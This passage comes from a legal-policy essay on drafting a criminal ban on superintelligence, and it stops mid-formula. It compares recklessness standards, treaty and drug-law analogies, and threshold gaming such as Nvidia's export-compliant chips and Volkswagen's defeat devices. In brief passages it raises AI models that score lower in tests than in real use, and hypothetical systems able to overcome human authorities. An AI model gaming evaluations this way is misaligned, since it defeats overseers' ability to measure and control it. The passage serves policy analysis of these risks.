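A company can also get notice from officials. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law on drug paraphernalia and observed that a business may be able to clarify a rule by asking the authorities. A ban on superintelligence could give companies a right to a binding answer before they train a model.

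Clause 29 of the UK bill offers a stronger technique. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop or change an activity if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level in a precursor skill, even if the company had broken no law. The order would have to give reasons, identify the activity or systems it covers, and expire within six months unless renewed. Disobeying it would carry up to two years in prison. The minister would still have broad discretion to judge the danger, but the offence would be clearly defined as disobeying a written order. When it is unclear whether the ban covers a system, this is much fairer than prosecuting the company first and leaving the jury to decide.

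### What the defendant must have known

Reason objects that the criminal penalties in S.5493 cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as a driver does by speeding past a school. But AI developers often cannot predict which abilities a training run will produce. The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons is weak here because people build those weapons intentionally.

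Suppose a laboratory believes that each run has a 2% chance of producing a listed trait. If 2% is not a substantial risk, the laboratory can do ten such runs, with about an 18% chance that at least one produces the trait. If 2% is substantial, nearly every frontier run may be reckless, and the law in effect bans frontier training. A jury can also consider how bad the outcome would be. A prosecutor who convinced jurors that superintelligence would kill everyone could call even a 0.1% risk substantial, and the verdict would then depend mostly on the jurors' views about AI.

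A recklessness standard also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because a developer who runs few tests has fewer warnings to disregard. US courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that merely kept its testing budget small would often escape liability.

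ControlAI tried to close this gap in the UK bill. The bill treats a developer as reckless for failing to give due consideration to a substantial risk when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have done so. Someone who never thought about the risk could therefore be guilty. The House of Lords rejected a similar test for criminal damage in *R v G* (2003), where two boys, aged 11 and 12, had set fire to some newspapers without realising that the fire would spread to a shop. The bill avoids the unfairness of judging children as adults, because it compares the defendant with somebody equally expert. This standard is reasonable for a laboratory with hundreds of specialists, but less so for one of its junior engineers.

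Harsh penalties may also lead people to hide accidents, so the bill requires the minister to create a scheme for self-reporting unintended results. The scheme would protect only those who had taken prescribed precautions, which should discourage companies from training carelessly and confessing later. However, the offences take effect three months after the bill becomes law, while the minister has six months to create the scheme. For up to three months, a company that discovered a prohibited ability by accident could face prosecution without any scheme to report under.

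The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, uses recklessness in a less troublesome way, because a court would be examining harm that had already happened. The bill would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. S.5493, by contrast, could punish someone for a system that had hurt nobody.

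A ban can avoid requiring developers to predict abilities that can't be predicted. It should be a crime to knowingly start a training run without permission. Once a test reveals a prohibited ability, the developer should have a fixed period, perhaps three days, to stop the run, secure the weights and report the result. Knowingly failing to do so would be a separate crime. A manager who ignored a specific warning, such as a bad result from the company's own tests, could still be liable for recklessness.

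### Chemical weapons

Drafters in other fields have had to cover dangerous things that nobody had yet invented. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers them by applying its test of purpose, type and quantity to every toxic chemical, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but they do not limit the ban.

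The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Because it was unlisted, it was not subject to declarations and routine inspections. The parties fixed this by adding Novichok agents to the schedules, a change that took effect in 2020.

The criterion has caused trouble because it depends on purpose, and law enforcement is one of the permitted purposes. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Countries argued for years about whether the law enforcement exception covered such chemicals, until the parties decided in 2021 that it did not allow police to use them as aerosols.

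The breadth of the criterion also led to *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's doorknob, car and mailbox, causing a minor burn, and prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the treaty. The definition seemed to cover what she did, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon.

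Under *Bond*, courts may use the ordinary meaning of a defined term to narrow its definition, so a judge who thinks of superintelligence as a godlike machine might exclude the current models that S.5493 seems meant to cover. Others might take the word to mean all AI, since an order by President Trump has renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). A drafter can keep "superintelligence" in the bill's title for voters and use a neutral term, such as "prohibited AI system", in the offences.

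The treaty's two layers are worth copying. A statute could ban systems by description and use a list of designs, abilities and FLOP limits to decide which projects need inspection. But it should leave out the treaty's purpose test. A poison locked in a cupboard at a pesticide factory is harmless, but a superintelligence might be uncontrollable even if a laboratory built it to cure cancer.

### Drug analogues

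In the early 1980s, chemists could avoid American drug laws by slightly changing an illegal molecule. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. The Act treats an unlisted substance intended for human consumption like a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a tightly restricted drug and it either has a similar or stronger effect or is claimed to have one.

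"Substantially similar" has no agreed scientific meaning, and experts often disagree about particular molecules. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado held the law too vague to apply to a drug called AET. Juries could also reach different conclusions about the same substance. Congress eventually went back to listing many synthetic drugs by name.

*McFadden v. United States* (2015) concerned a man who had sold stimulants known as bath salts in packets marked "not for human consumption". The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove either that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even without knowing what it was, or that the defendant knew the features that made it an analogue, even without knowing that it was illegal. The Court added that this requirement reduced any problem of vagueness.

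A ban on superintelligence could use the same method. Once regulators had prohibited one model, the law could cover any model with substantially similar or greater abilities on a published set of tests. Prosecutors would have to prove that an executive knew of the prohibition or had seen the results that put the model in the prohibited group. The offence should begin after the tests, because a developer learns a model's abilities only by testing it, whereas a chemist can draw a molecule before making it. S.5493 requires only recklessness, which is easier to prove than the knowledge required in *McFadden*. That standard would therefore do less to cure the vagueness in the bill's definitions.

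### The undefined nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining an explosion. The negotiators had trouble agreeing on a list of permitted experiments, and any list might have taught countries how to test weapons legally. The broad wording covers every bomb design, including those nobody had thought of in 1996.

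The ban has been hard to verify for very small tests. The United States reads the treaty as prohibiting any nuclear yield but permitting experiments that never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2019, US officials said Russia had probably conducted tests that violated this zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. Monitoring stations can easily detect large explosions but may miss very small ones, and on-site inspections could not begin because the treaty was not in force.

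Leaving a central term undefined works best when most violations are obvious and the parties share an understanding of the rest. Superintelligence meets neither condition, because developing it produces no signal like the seismic waves from a nuclear test, and the word has no agreed meaning. A treaty could still use undefined terms to state its aim, as long as annexes set out what inspectors check. But a criminal statute must define its terms, because defendants are entitled to fair notice of what is prohibited.

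### Who may move the line

A legislature has the best claim to decide which acts should be punished with prison, but it is slow. S.2938 is meant to combine Congress's authority with an agency's expertise. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for a permanent framework within 360 days and update it at least once a year, but the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A time limit suits a study, but a permanent ban should not depend on a programme that could lapse.

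An agency can act faster, and the Supreme Court has allowed one to create temporary crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Congress should expressly give a superintelligence regulator this kind of power and set its limits. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so a regulator cannot count on them to accept its interpretation of a vague definition.

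The UK bill relies more on a minister. Parliament would have to vote to approve any new precursor skills the minister added, while new precursor resources would take effect unless Parliament objected. The drafters probably wanted a vote on new accelerants too, but the clause refers to the wrong subsection. As written, the clause would let the minister add a new kind of forbidden research, punishable by life in prison, without a vote.

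Expert boards usually advise rather than decide, as the one in S.5493 would. This is sensible because experts can estimate how capable a model is but have no special authority on how much danger the public should accept. The law could still require the agency to publish the board's advice and explain any departure from it.

A treaty body has to act quickly without losing its members' consent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let the head of the agency change a FLOP limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the 15-member executive council approved it. Approval would require only a majority of those voting, so at a meeting of ten members, six could keep a new limit in place over the objections of both the United States and China. Those two countries might refuse to sign on those terms, which may be why Scher and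 colleagues would give them a veto over exceptions.

Under the voting rules, the council needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, to authorise one large run for a medical project, but only a simple majority to approve a higher limit for everybody. A drafter should make the general change at least as hard to approve as the exception.

### The burden of proof before and after training

The same evidence can justify refusing a licence before training but be too weak for a conviction afterwards. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a planned model would be prohibited. If the developer needs a licence and has to show that the model would almost certainly be legal, the regulator will refuse the licence. If the developer trains the model anyway and tests leave the estimate at 30%, a criminal court must acquit on any charge that depends on the model being prohibited.

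| Stage | Who has to prove the case | Result if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | Developer | The run does not start |
| Suspension order | Official, who needs a reasonable belief | The activity may have to stop |
| Criminal trial | Prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittal |

A ban should therefore use licensing to settle most doubtful cases before training. A company that is refused a licence loses time and money, but nobody goes to prison, so it is fair to make the company prove that its planned model is permitted. If the company trained the model after a refusal, the prosecutor would need to prove only that it did so without permission.

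Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, the agency may refuse a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if it gets too little access to the data. But if the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved by default. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, subject to appeal, but only if it gives notice. Since the drafters believe this technology could kill everyone, the default should be refusal, with a quick appeal for companies that the agency keeps waiting.

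A legislature can shift part of the burden of proof to the defendant. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to make defendants prove a defence that did not contradict any element of the crime. Congress could probably make a company prove that it qualified for a narrow AI exemption, since the company has the training records. But if superintelligence was an element of the crime, Congress could not make the company prove that its model was not a superintelligence.

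British courts also limit how far a law can shift the burden of proof to defendants. Under the UK bill, individuals who say they took part in prohibited work innocently have to "show" it. A court might decide that this conflicts with the presumption of innocence and require defendants only to produce some evidence, after which the prosecutor would have to disprove the defence. The House of Lords did this in 2004 with a defence in the Terrorism Act 2000. The drafter could write that lighter burden into the bill for employees and keep the heavier one for executives, who decide what a laboratory trains and can find out its test results.

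## Test a draft on the same hard cases

Applying a definition to a fixed list of systems can reveal many of its faults before a court finds them. The drafter should write down the facts about each system first, or they may imagine a weaker machine whenever the wording gives an awkward answer. Two people should then decide separately whether the definition covers each system. If they still disagree after reading each other's reasons, the verdict is "unclear", since a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could disagree in the same way.

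Five tests represent the main approaches. The petition's test covers AI that is better than all humans at essentially everything. The broad-range test, from Sanders and Casar's summary, covers AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The three-property test uses Aguirre's thresholds for strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. The power test is clause 3 of the UK bill, on overcoming human authorities. The last test is the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP on new training. Each test applies to a system as it stands, without the separate bans on development and precursors that accompany some of these definitions.

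### Three real systems

The chess engine is AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained in 2017. It learned chess in nine hours, while about 5,000 chips generated games in which it played itself. Each chip could do up to 9.2 × 10^13 operations a second, so the games took at most about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. That is far below the limit, but if the games counted as training, the treaty draft would still require international approval for a chess program. The chips also worked in whole numbers, so a limit on floating-point operations alone would miss nearly all of this work. S.2938 would include it because the bill counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to Congress Docket.

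The protein-structure predictor is AlphaFold, which took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of Aguirre's figure for GPT-4.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is probably the strongest generally available model of December 2026, judging by the Epoch AI tests described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so there is little doubt that they are autonomous.

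Fable's training compute is less certain, because Anthropic does not usually publish such figures. It is almost certainly above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's total, but anything more exact would be a guess. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had already passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, charts Epoch's estimates up to August 2026 and warns that those for recent, undisclosed models may change.

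### Five imaginary systems

The other five systems do not exist, so the drafter has to choose their abilities and training compute.

| System | What it can do | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Proves theorems better than anyone, but produces only formal proofs | 5 × 10^24 |
| Oracle | Answers questions in nearly every field as well as a leading expert; has no goals | 10^26 |
| Fast worker | Does any desk job as well as a good professional, 1,000 times faster and with little supervision | 10^26 |
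| 100,000 copies | Share a goal and assign one another work; match the best human teams on work they can divide, in many fields | 5 × 10^23 |
| Research pipeline | 10,000 agents choose AI experiments, write the code and adopt each better model; people set only the budget | 5 × 10^23 at most in any run |

A "permitted model" means something different under each test, so the copies are of a model weak enough that all five tests allow it when it works alone. The pipeline started with the same model and has become better than human researchers at AI research but not at other work.

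### The verdicts

| System | Better than all humans | Broad range | Three properties | Power over authorities | Above 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AlphaFold | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Banned |
| Mathematician | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Banned |
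| Oracle | Allowed | Banned | Unclear | Unclear | Banned |
| Fast worker | Unclear | Banned | Banned | Unclear | Banned |
| 100,000 copies | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Research pipeline | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |

All five tests allow AlphaZero and AlphaFold, so these two cases cannot show which draft is better. They are still worth keeping on the list because a draft that bans either has a serious fault.

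Fable's status is unclear under all three tests, for a different reason each time. Under the broad-range test, the verdict depends on whether "human" means the median adult or a skilled practitioner. Under the three-property test, Fable is clearly autonomous and general, but the evidence conflicts on whether it matches experts across a broad range of tasks. Under the power test, the verdict depends on whether "can" means that success is probable or only possible.

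A prosecutor might argue that the mathematician meets the broad-range test because geometry, statistics and number theory are different tasks. A court should reject that argument, since the same reasoning would count openings, endgames and chess puzzles as different tasks for AlphaZero. The power test is harder to apply. Much of modern encryption rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If the system found a fast solution to one, an attacker could use it to read police or military messages. People would still have to turn the solution into working software, and clause 3 does not settle whether their help counts against the system.

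The tests disagree most about the oracle. It matches human experts in nearly every field, so the broad-range test bans it even though it never acts. The petition allows it because it is no better than the leading experts. Under the three-property test, the result depends on whether someone could easily turn it into an agent, and a court would want to know who could access the weights. Under the power test, the result depends on what the oracle's users could achieve with its advice.

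The petition's test sets no time limit, and the fast worker's result depends on one. With no limit, the best specialists would beat it, since it is only as good as a good professional. If the humans and the machine each had one hour, it could do 1,000 hours of work and would beat nearly everyone at nearly everything. The result of the power test is unclear because nobody knows whether one tireless worker at that speed could overcome a police force.

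The FLOP limit bans the fast worker because of the computation used to train it, and would ban it even if it ran at human pace. Aguirre's separate cap on running a system, 10^20 FLOP per second, does address speed, but whether it bans the fast worker depends on how much computation the worker uses per task. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each question in a puzzle test, where people take 10 to 100 seconds per question. Matching their speed would have taken about 10^20 FLOP per second, the entire cap. A fast worker that used as much computation per question as o3 would need about 1,000 times the cap. But one the size of DeepSeek-V3 that wrote 5,000 tokens a second, roughly 1,000 times the pace of speech, would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the cap.

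Most of the doubt about the copies is over the word "system". The broad-range and three-property tests ban the 100,000 copies if they count as one system, but allow every one of them if they count as 100,000 systems. The result of the power test would be unclear even if a court treated the copies as one system, because somebody would still have to estimate whether they could overcome the authorities.

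### The research pipeline

None of the five tests clearly bans the pipeline, although it may be the system on the list most likely to produce a superintelligence. It is good at only one kind of work, so the petition and the three-property test allow it. Its next model might match people across a broad range of tasks, but the US summary does not specify whether letting the pipeline run for another month counts as an easy modification. Clause 3 also does not specify whether a system counts as able to overcome the police if it could build something that can.

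The UK bill deals with the pipeline by separately banning the activity. ControlAI's text prohibits work aimed at letting AI do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The pipeline's operators would be guilty because they approve only the budget.

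This clause is less clear about research that people do with AI. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered only one task, and because it compared two models, it does not show how much either helps compared with having no AI.

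The UK clause lists making training code faster as a kind of research it covers. A participant who chose each method and asked the model to write the code would not break the ban. One who told the model to make the script faster, left it to work alone and kept the best result might break it, if a court thought the choice of method was a material stage. The clause clearly bans the pipeline but leaves some doubt about a few hours of ordinary work at an AI company. A drafter could remove much of that doubt by exempting work below a set amount of computation.

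### Fewest unclear verdicts

The FLOP limit is the only test with no unclear verdicts. The petition's test has one, the broad-range and three-property tests have three each, and the power test has six. A low count alone does not make a test the best choice, because a definition that banned nothing would also have no unclear verdicts. The petition's test is close to such a definition, since it does not clearly ban any of the eight systems.

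The FLOP limit is clear partly because it bans too much. It prohibits the mathematician, which can only write proofs. It also prohibits Fable, which is a mistake if the law is meant to stop only superintelligence, but not if it is meant to stop progress earlier. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Even more will have passed 10^24. The limit also bans too little, because it allows both the copies and the pipeline.

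Raising the limit to 10^27, Aguirre's figure, would change four of the eight verdicts. The mathematician, the oracle and the fast worker would become legal. Fable's status would become unclear, because nobody outside Anthropic can be sure whether it exceeds 10^27. Newer models are not always larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of initial training to continue the trend, but OpenAI broke it. A researcher at Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

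Under a real law, an inspector could demand the records, so uncertainty about Fable's total would matter less. Most of the unclear verdicts under the other tests would remain even if the inspector knew everything about the system, because it is unclear what the words in those tests mean.

### One added sentence

The drafter could settle several verdicts by specifying in one sentence that "system" includes all the AI that one operator runs toward a shared goal, judged at the speed at which it runs.

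| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast worker | Better than all humans | Unclear | Banned |
| 100,000 copies | Broad range | Unclear | Banned |
| 100,000 copies | Three properties | Unclear | Banned |

The fast worker's verdict changes because the humans and the machine would now have the same deadline, and the petition's phrase "essentially all" allows for a few tasks where extra time doesn't help. The number of unclear verdicts falls from 13 to 10, with none left under the petition's test. That test would then ban the fast worker without banning anything harmless on the list.

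Under this sentence, a bank that set several thousand legal agents to rewrite its old software might break the law, because the agents together would count as a single system. The eight cases do not cover this problem, so a useful ninth would be a large company's ordinary use of agents. If the amended draft bans that use, the drafter could require a minimum number of copies, or exempt groups whose work human managers really direct.

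The FLOP limit needs a different change, because the added sentence does not affect how much computation went into training. Aguirre would count all the computation behind an output, including that of other AI systems that contributed to it. Suppose each of the 100,000 copies uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and writes 50 tokens a second. Together they use about 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Their training accounts for half of the 10^24 limit, and if each copy's work feeds into the others', they would use up the other half in about 16 days. The pipeline's 10,000 agents would take about five months at the same rate, or less if they ran large experiments. The copies and the pipeline would both change from allowed to banned, while a single copy could run for over 4,000 years before reaching the limit.

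Aguirre's method stops counting earlier computation at any point where a person has significantly changed the input. An operator could therefore pay someone to rewrite the agents' plans every fortnight and start again from a lower total. A drafter using this method would need to define a significant change, which could bring back some of the uncertainty that a FLOP limit is meant to avoid.

### Running another draft

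The same list can test other definitions, such as the one in S.2938, which requires long autonomous operation, at least human-level performance in most domains or tasks, and the potential for self-modification. This definition clearly allows AlphaZero, AlphaFold and the mathematician. The other five cases are unclear, two more than under the three-property test. The fast worker is one of them because it may have no access to its own code. A drafter who borrowed this definition for a criminal ban could drop the self-modification requirement, which would make the fast worker clearly illegal while still allowing AlphaZero, AlphaFold and the mathematician.

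## Keep the line from drifting: capability creep, threshold gaming and ratchets

A draft law can classify the AI systems of 2026 sensibly and still fail ten years later, even if nobody breaks or repeals it. Permitted systems may grow stronger in steps too small to attract attention. Companies may design systems to satisfy only the law's exact wording, and officials may move the line until it no longer serves its purpose.

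### Capability creep

Suppose a law requires an official review only when a new version of a permitted system is more than 10% better than the version before it. A company releases ten new versions, each 8% better than the last, and none of them needs a review. But the gains compound. The tenth version is 1.08^10, or about 2.16, times as good as the original, a gain of 116%. After 30 such releases the system is ten times as good. (Percentages like these need a measure with no maximum, such as METR's time horizon.)

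The company could avoid the review without meaning to, since software firms normally release small, frequent updates. Test error makes the problem worse, because a true gain of 8% may be too small for the tests to detect.

Philosophers know this pattern as the sorites paradox. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet eventually no heap is left. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article, lists it among four types of slippery-slope argument. The UK bill is vulnerable to it because several of its rules depend on a "material improvement" in a listed skill. If a court compared each model only with the one before, a laboratory could make large gains over a series of models without any single improvement being material.

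A system can also become more powerful while its model stays the same. For example, a hospital might buy an assistant to draft letters. The next year it might let the assistant book appointments, then order tests with a doctor's approval, and then order them without approval. A rule that required review only of new models would miss these changes.

Dependence grows in a similar way. If the hospital loses 10% of its clerks each year without replacing them, after five years it has 59% of its original clerks. Switching off the assistant would have been a nuisance in the first year, but by the fifth it would force clinics to close. An inspector who finds that the assistant has become too powerful will then face much stronger pressure to leave it running.

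### Chips built to fit under a limit

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI. The rule covered a chip only if it reached set thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. About a month later, Nvidia was offering China a new chip, the A800, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The A100 exchanged data at the threshold speed of 600 gigabytes a second, but the A800 ran at 400 and so complied with the rule. Tech Monitor reported that Nvidia said the new chip met the government's "clear test".

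A similar chip, the H800, followed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.788 million hours of H800 time, equivalent to running 2,000 of the chips for about 58 days. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, V3 matched or exceeded leading American models such as GPT-4o. The limit had slowed one function of the chips but had not prevented the kind of work that worried the government.

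A year after the original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange test. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that a chip would be restricted if it exceeded either the old limit on processing power or a new limit on "performance density", which is processing power divided by the chip's area. A summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, says the density limit was meant to stop buyers from using a larger number of smaller chips instead.

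Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. One of the new restrictions applied only to chips with a processing score of at least 2,400 and above a certain density, according to Export Compliance Daily. The H20 scores 2,368, about 1.3% below that threshold. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*). Nvidia had announced the H20 the month before, but the government did not restrict it until spring 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

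Nvidia broke no rule by selling these chips, and a company that builds AI to fit under a ceiling would not break one either. The drafter's mistake would be to measure something that a company can easily reduce while keeping the dangerous ability. The 2022 rule also joined its two limits with "and", so Nvidia had to reduce only one of them. Nvidia brought out a compliant chip in about a month, but the bureau took a year to respond.

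### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

Volkswagen broke the law by selling about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The affected models went back to 2009, but the agency did not accuse the company until September 2015.

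The cars passed the official test, so it could not have exposed the cheating. Regulators found the software only after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Researchers at West Virginia University had driven the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, about $7,300 a car, on top of other settlements worth billions.

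The US Environmental Protection Agency started screening cars for software designed to cheat emissions tests a week after it accused Volkswagen of using it, when most of the affected cars had already been sold. An AI regulator should therefore routinely check official scores against customers' results, without waiting for a scandal.

The American definition of a "defeat device" is also useful to a drafter because it covers any device that bypasses or disables a required emissions control, without mentioning intent. The omission matters more for AI than for cars, because a model might do worse in tests than in ordinary use without anyone having planned it. The law should count such a system as over the ceiling whether or not anyone planned the difference, and reserve punishment for people who arranged it or knew about it and kept quiet.

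### Firms that stop at 49 employees

In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, and an unusual number of firms stop just short of that. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that the laws cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. If a firm pays this on its whole payroll once it reaches 50, the fiftieth employee costs it about 2.15 salaries (that person's own plus 2.3% of 50 salaries), and many owners would reasonably decide not to hire.

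An AI company that keeps its systems actually weaker to stay under a ceiling is doing what the law requires, just as a firm that stays at 49 employees to avoid a rule that applies at 50 is in fact smaller. The regulator should worry only if the measured score stays low while the ability it is meant to measure keeps rising, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road.

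Bunching can help the regulator find out which is happening. Suppose that 40 systems are on the market, and the overall pattern of scores suggests about five should fall within 10% of the limit. If 15 do, companies have probably aimed for that range, and the regulator should retest those systems in other ways. The regulator can also reduce the incentive to bunch by phasing in duties such as reporting and audits well below the limit, so that one extra point doesn't trigger them all at once.

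### How a line rises

Companies can do all this without the line moving, but governments also move lines. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The H200 has more than three times the processing power that triggered the 2022 restrictions.

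The arguments for the change were largely commercial. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", and puts the government's share at 25% of sales. A regulator can also loosen a limit through its day-to-day decisions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the official overseeing the bureau pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia stopped the sales in November 2026, but the government had not withdrawn its permission (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

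A permitted AI system could raise a legal ceiling in much the same way. Once hospitals, banks and ministries rely on one generation of AI, the next looks like a modest improvement, and a country that refuses it appears to be falling behind. Legislators would then judge the new system against the last one rather than against the danger that led them to draw the line.

### The 14-day rule

The best-known scientific line of this kind limits research on human embryos to their first 14 days. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Around day 14 a structure called the primitive streak appears, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. The number was partly a compromise, but it was easy to understand and check, and many other countries adopted it.

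For decades the 14-day rule barely constrained scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Five years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from the list of prohibited work in its professional guidelines. It set no new limit, but called for public discussion and said that specialised committees could consider such research where the public supported it and local law allowed it.

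The statute has proved harder to change than the society's guidelines. The society's change had no effect on national laws, and only Parliament can enact the 28-day limit that Britain's fertility regulator proposed in 2024. The timing of the society's change suggests that the line held only until it restricted work that somebody wanted to do, though the society made the change openly and gave its reasons. A ban on superintelligence would be in the same position, since nobody can yet build what it prohibits.

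The definition of an embryo has caused a separate problem. In 2023 scientists in Israel reported growing a structure from stem cells, without egg or sperm, that closely resembled a 14-day embryo. Lawyers generally think such models fall outside the British limit. That may be right, because nobody has shown that a model could develop into a baby. But if one ever could, a limit based on how an embryo was made would no longer protect what Parliament cared about.

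Britain had faced this problem before. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but cloning does not involve fertilisation. In 2001 a judge held that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament passed an emergency law within three weeks. The House of Lords ruled in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003) that the Act had covered them, because Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos created outside the body. A drafter should not rely on a court to read a statute so generously. A definition of superintelligence that mentions neural networks or training runs could likewise fail to cover a system built another way.

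### How a line falls

Export controls have also become stricter over time. The 2023 rules covered some chips with a third of the processing power that the 2022 rules had required, if that power was packed densely enough on the chip. In 2024 the US government added the fast memory that AI chips need, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a Washington think tank's history of the controls. In November 2026 it restricted renting chips abroad, because Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026)). Each step closed a real gap, but together they cover far more than the original rule did.

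A ban on superintelligence could expand in the same way. A regulator that prohibits advanced hacking ability may find that good programming models keep acquiring it, and restrict those too. It may then restrict models that are good at the kind of reasoning programmers use. Officials have a personal reason to restrict more. They will be blamed if they permit a dangerous system, but they are unlikely to be blamed for prohibiting one that would have discovered a drug, because nobody can identify the patients it would have cured.

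The line can even move in both directions at once. In early 2026 the government reopened H200 sales while Congress was considering limits on remote access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described this as sending mixed signals.

### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

Both sides will warn of slippery slopes. AI companies will say that banning superintelligence leads to banning useful software, and campaigners will say that any exemption leads to superintelligence. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, explains how to judge such warnings. It defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision A, which you might like, materially increases the chance that others will bring about B, which you oppose. A does not have to make B logically necessary or even probable.

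This definition implies a simple test. Let *b* be the benefit of A by itself, *L* the loss if B happens, *p*₀ the chance of B without A, and *p*₁ the chance of B with A. The slope is a good enough reason to reject A if:

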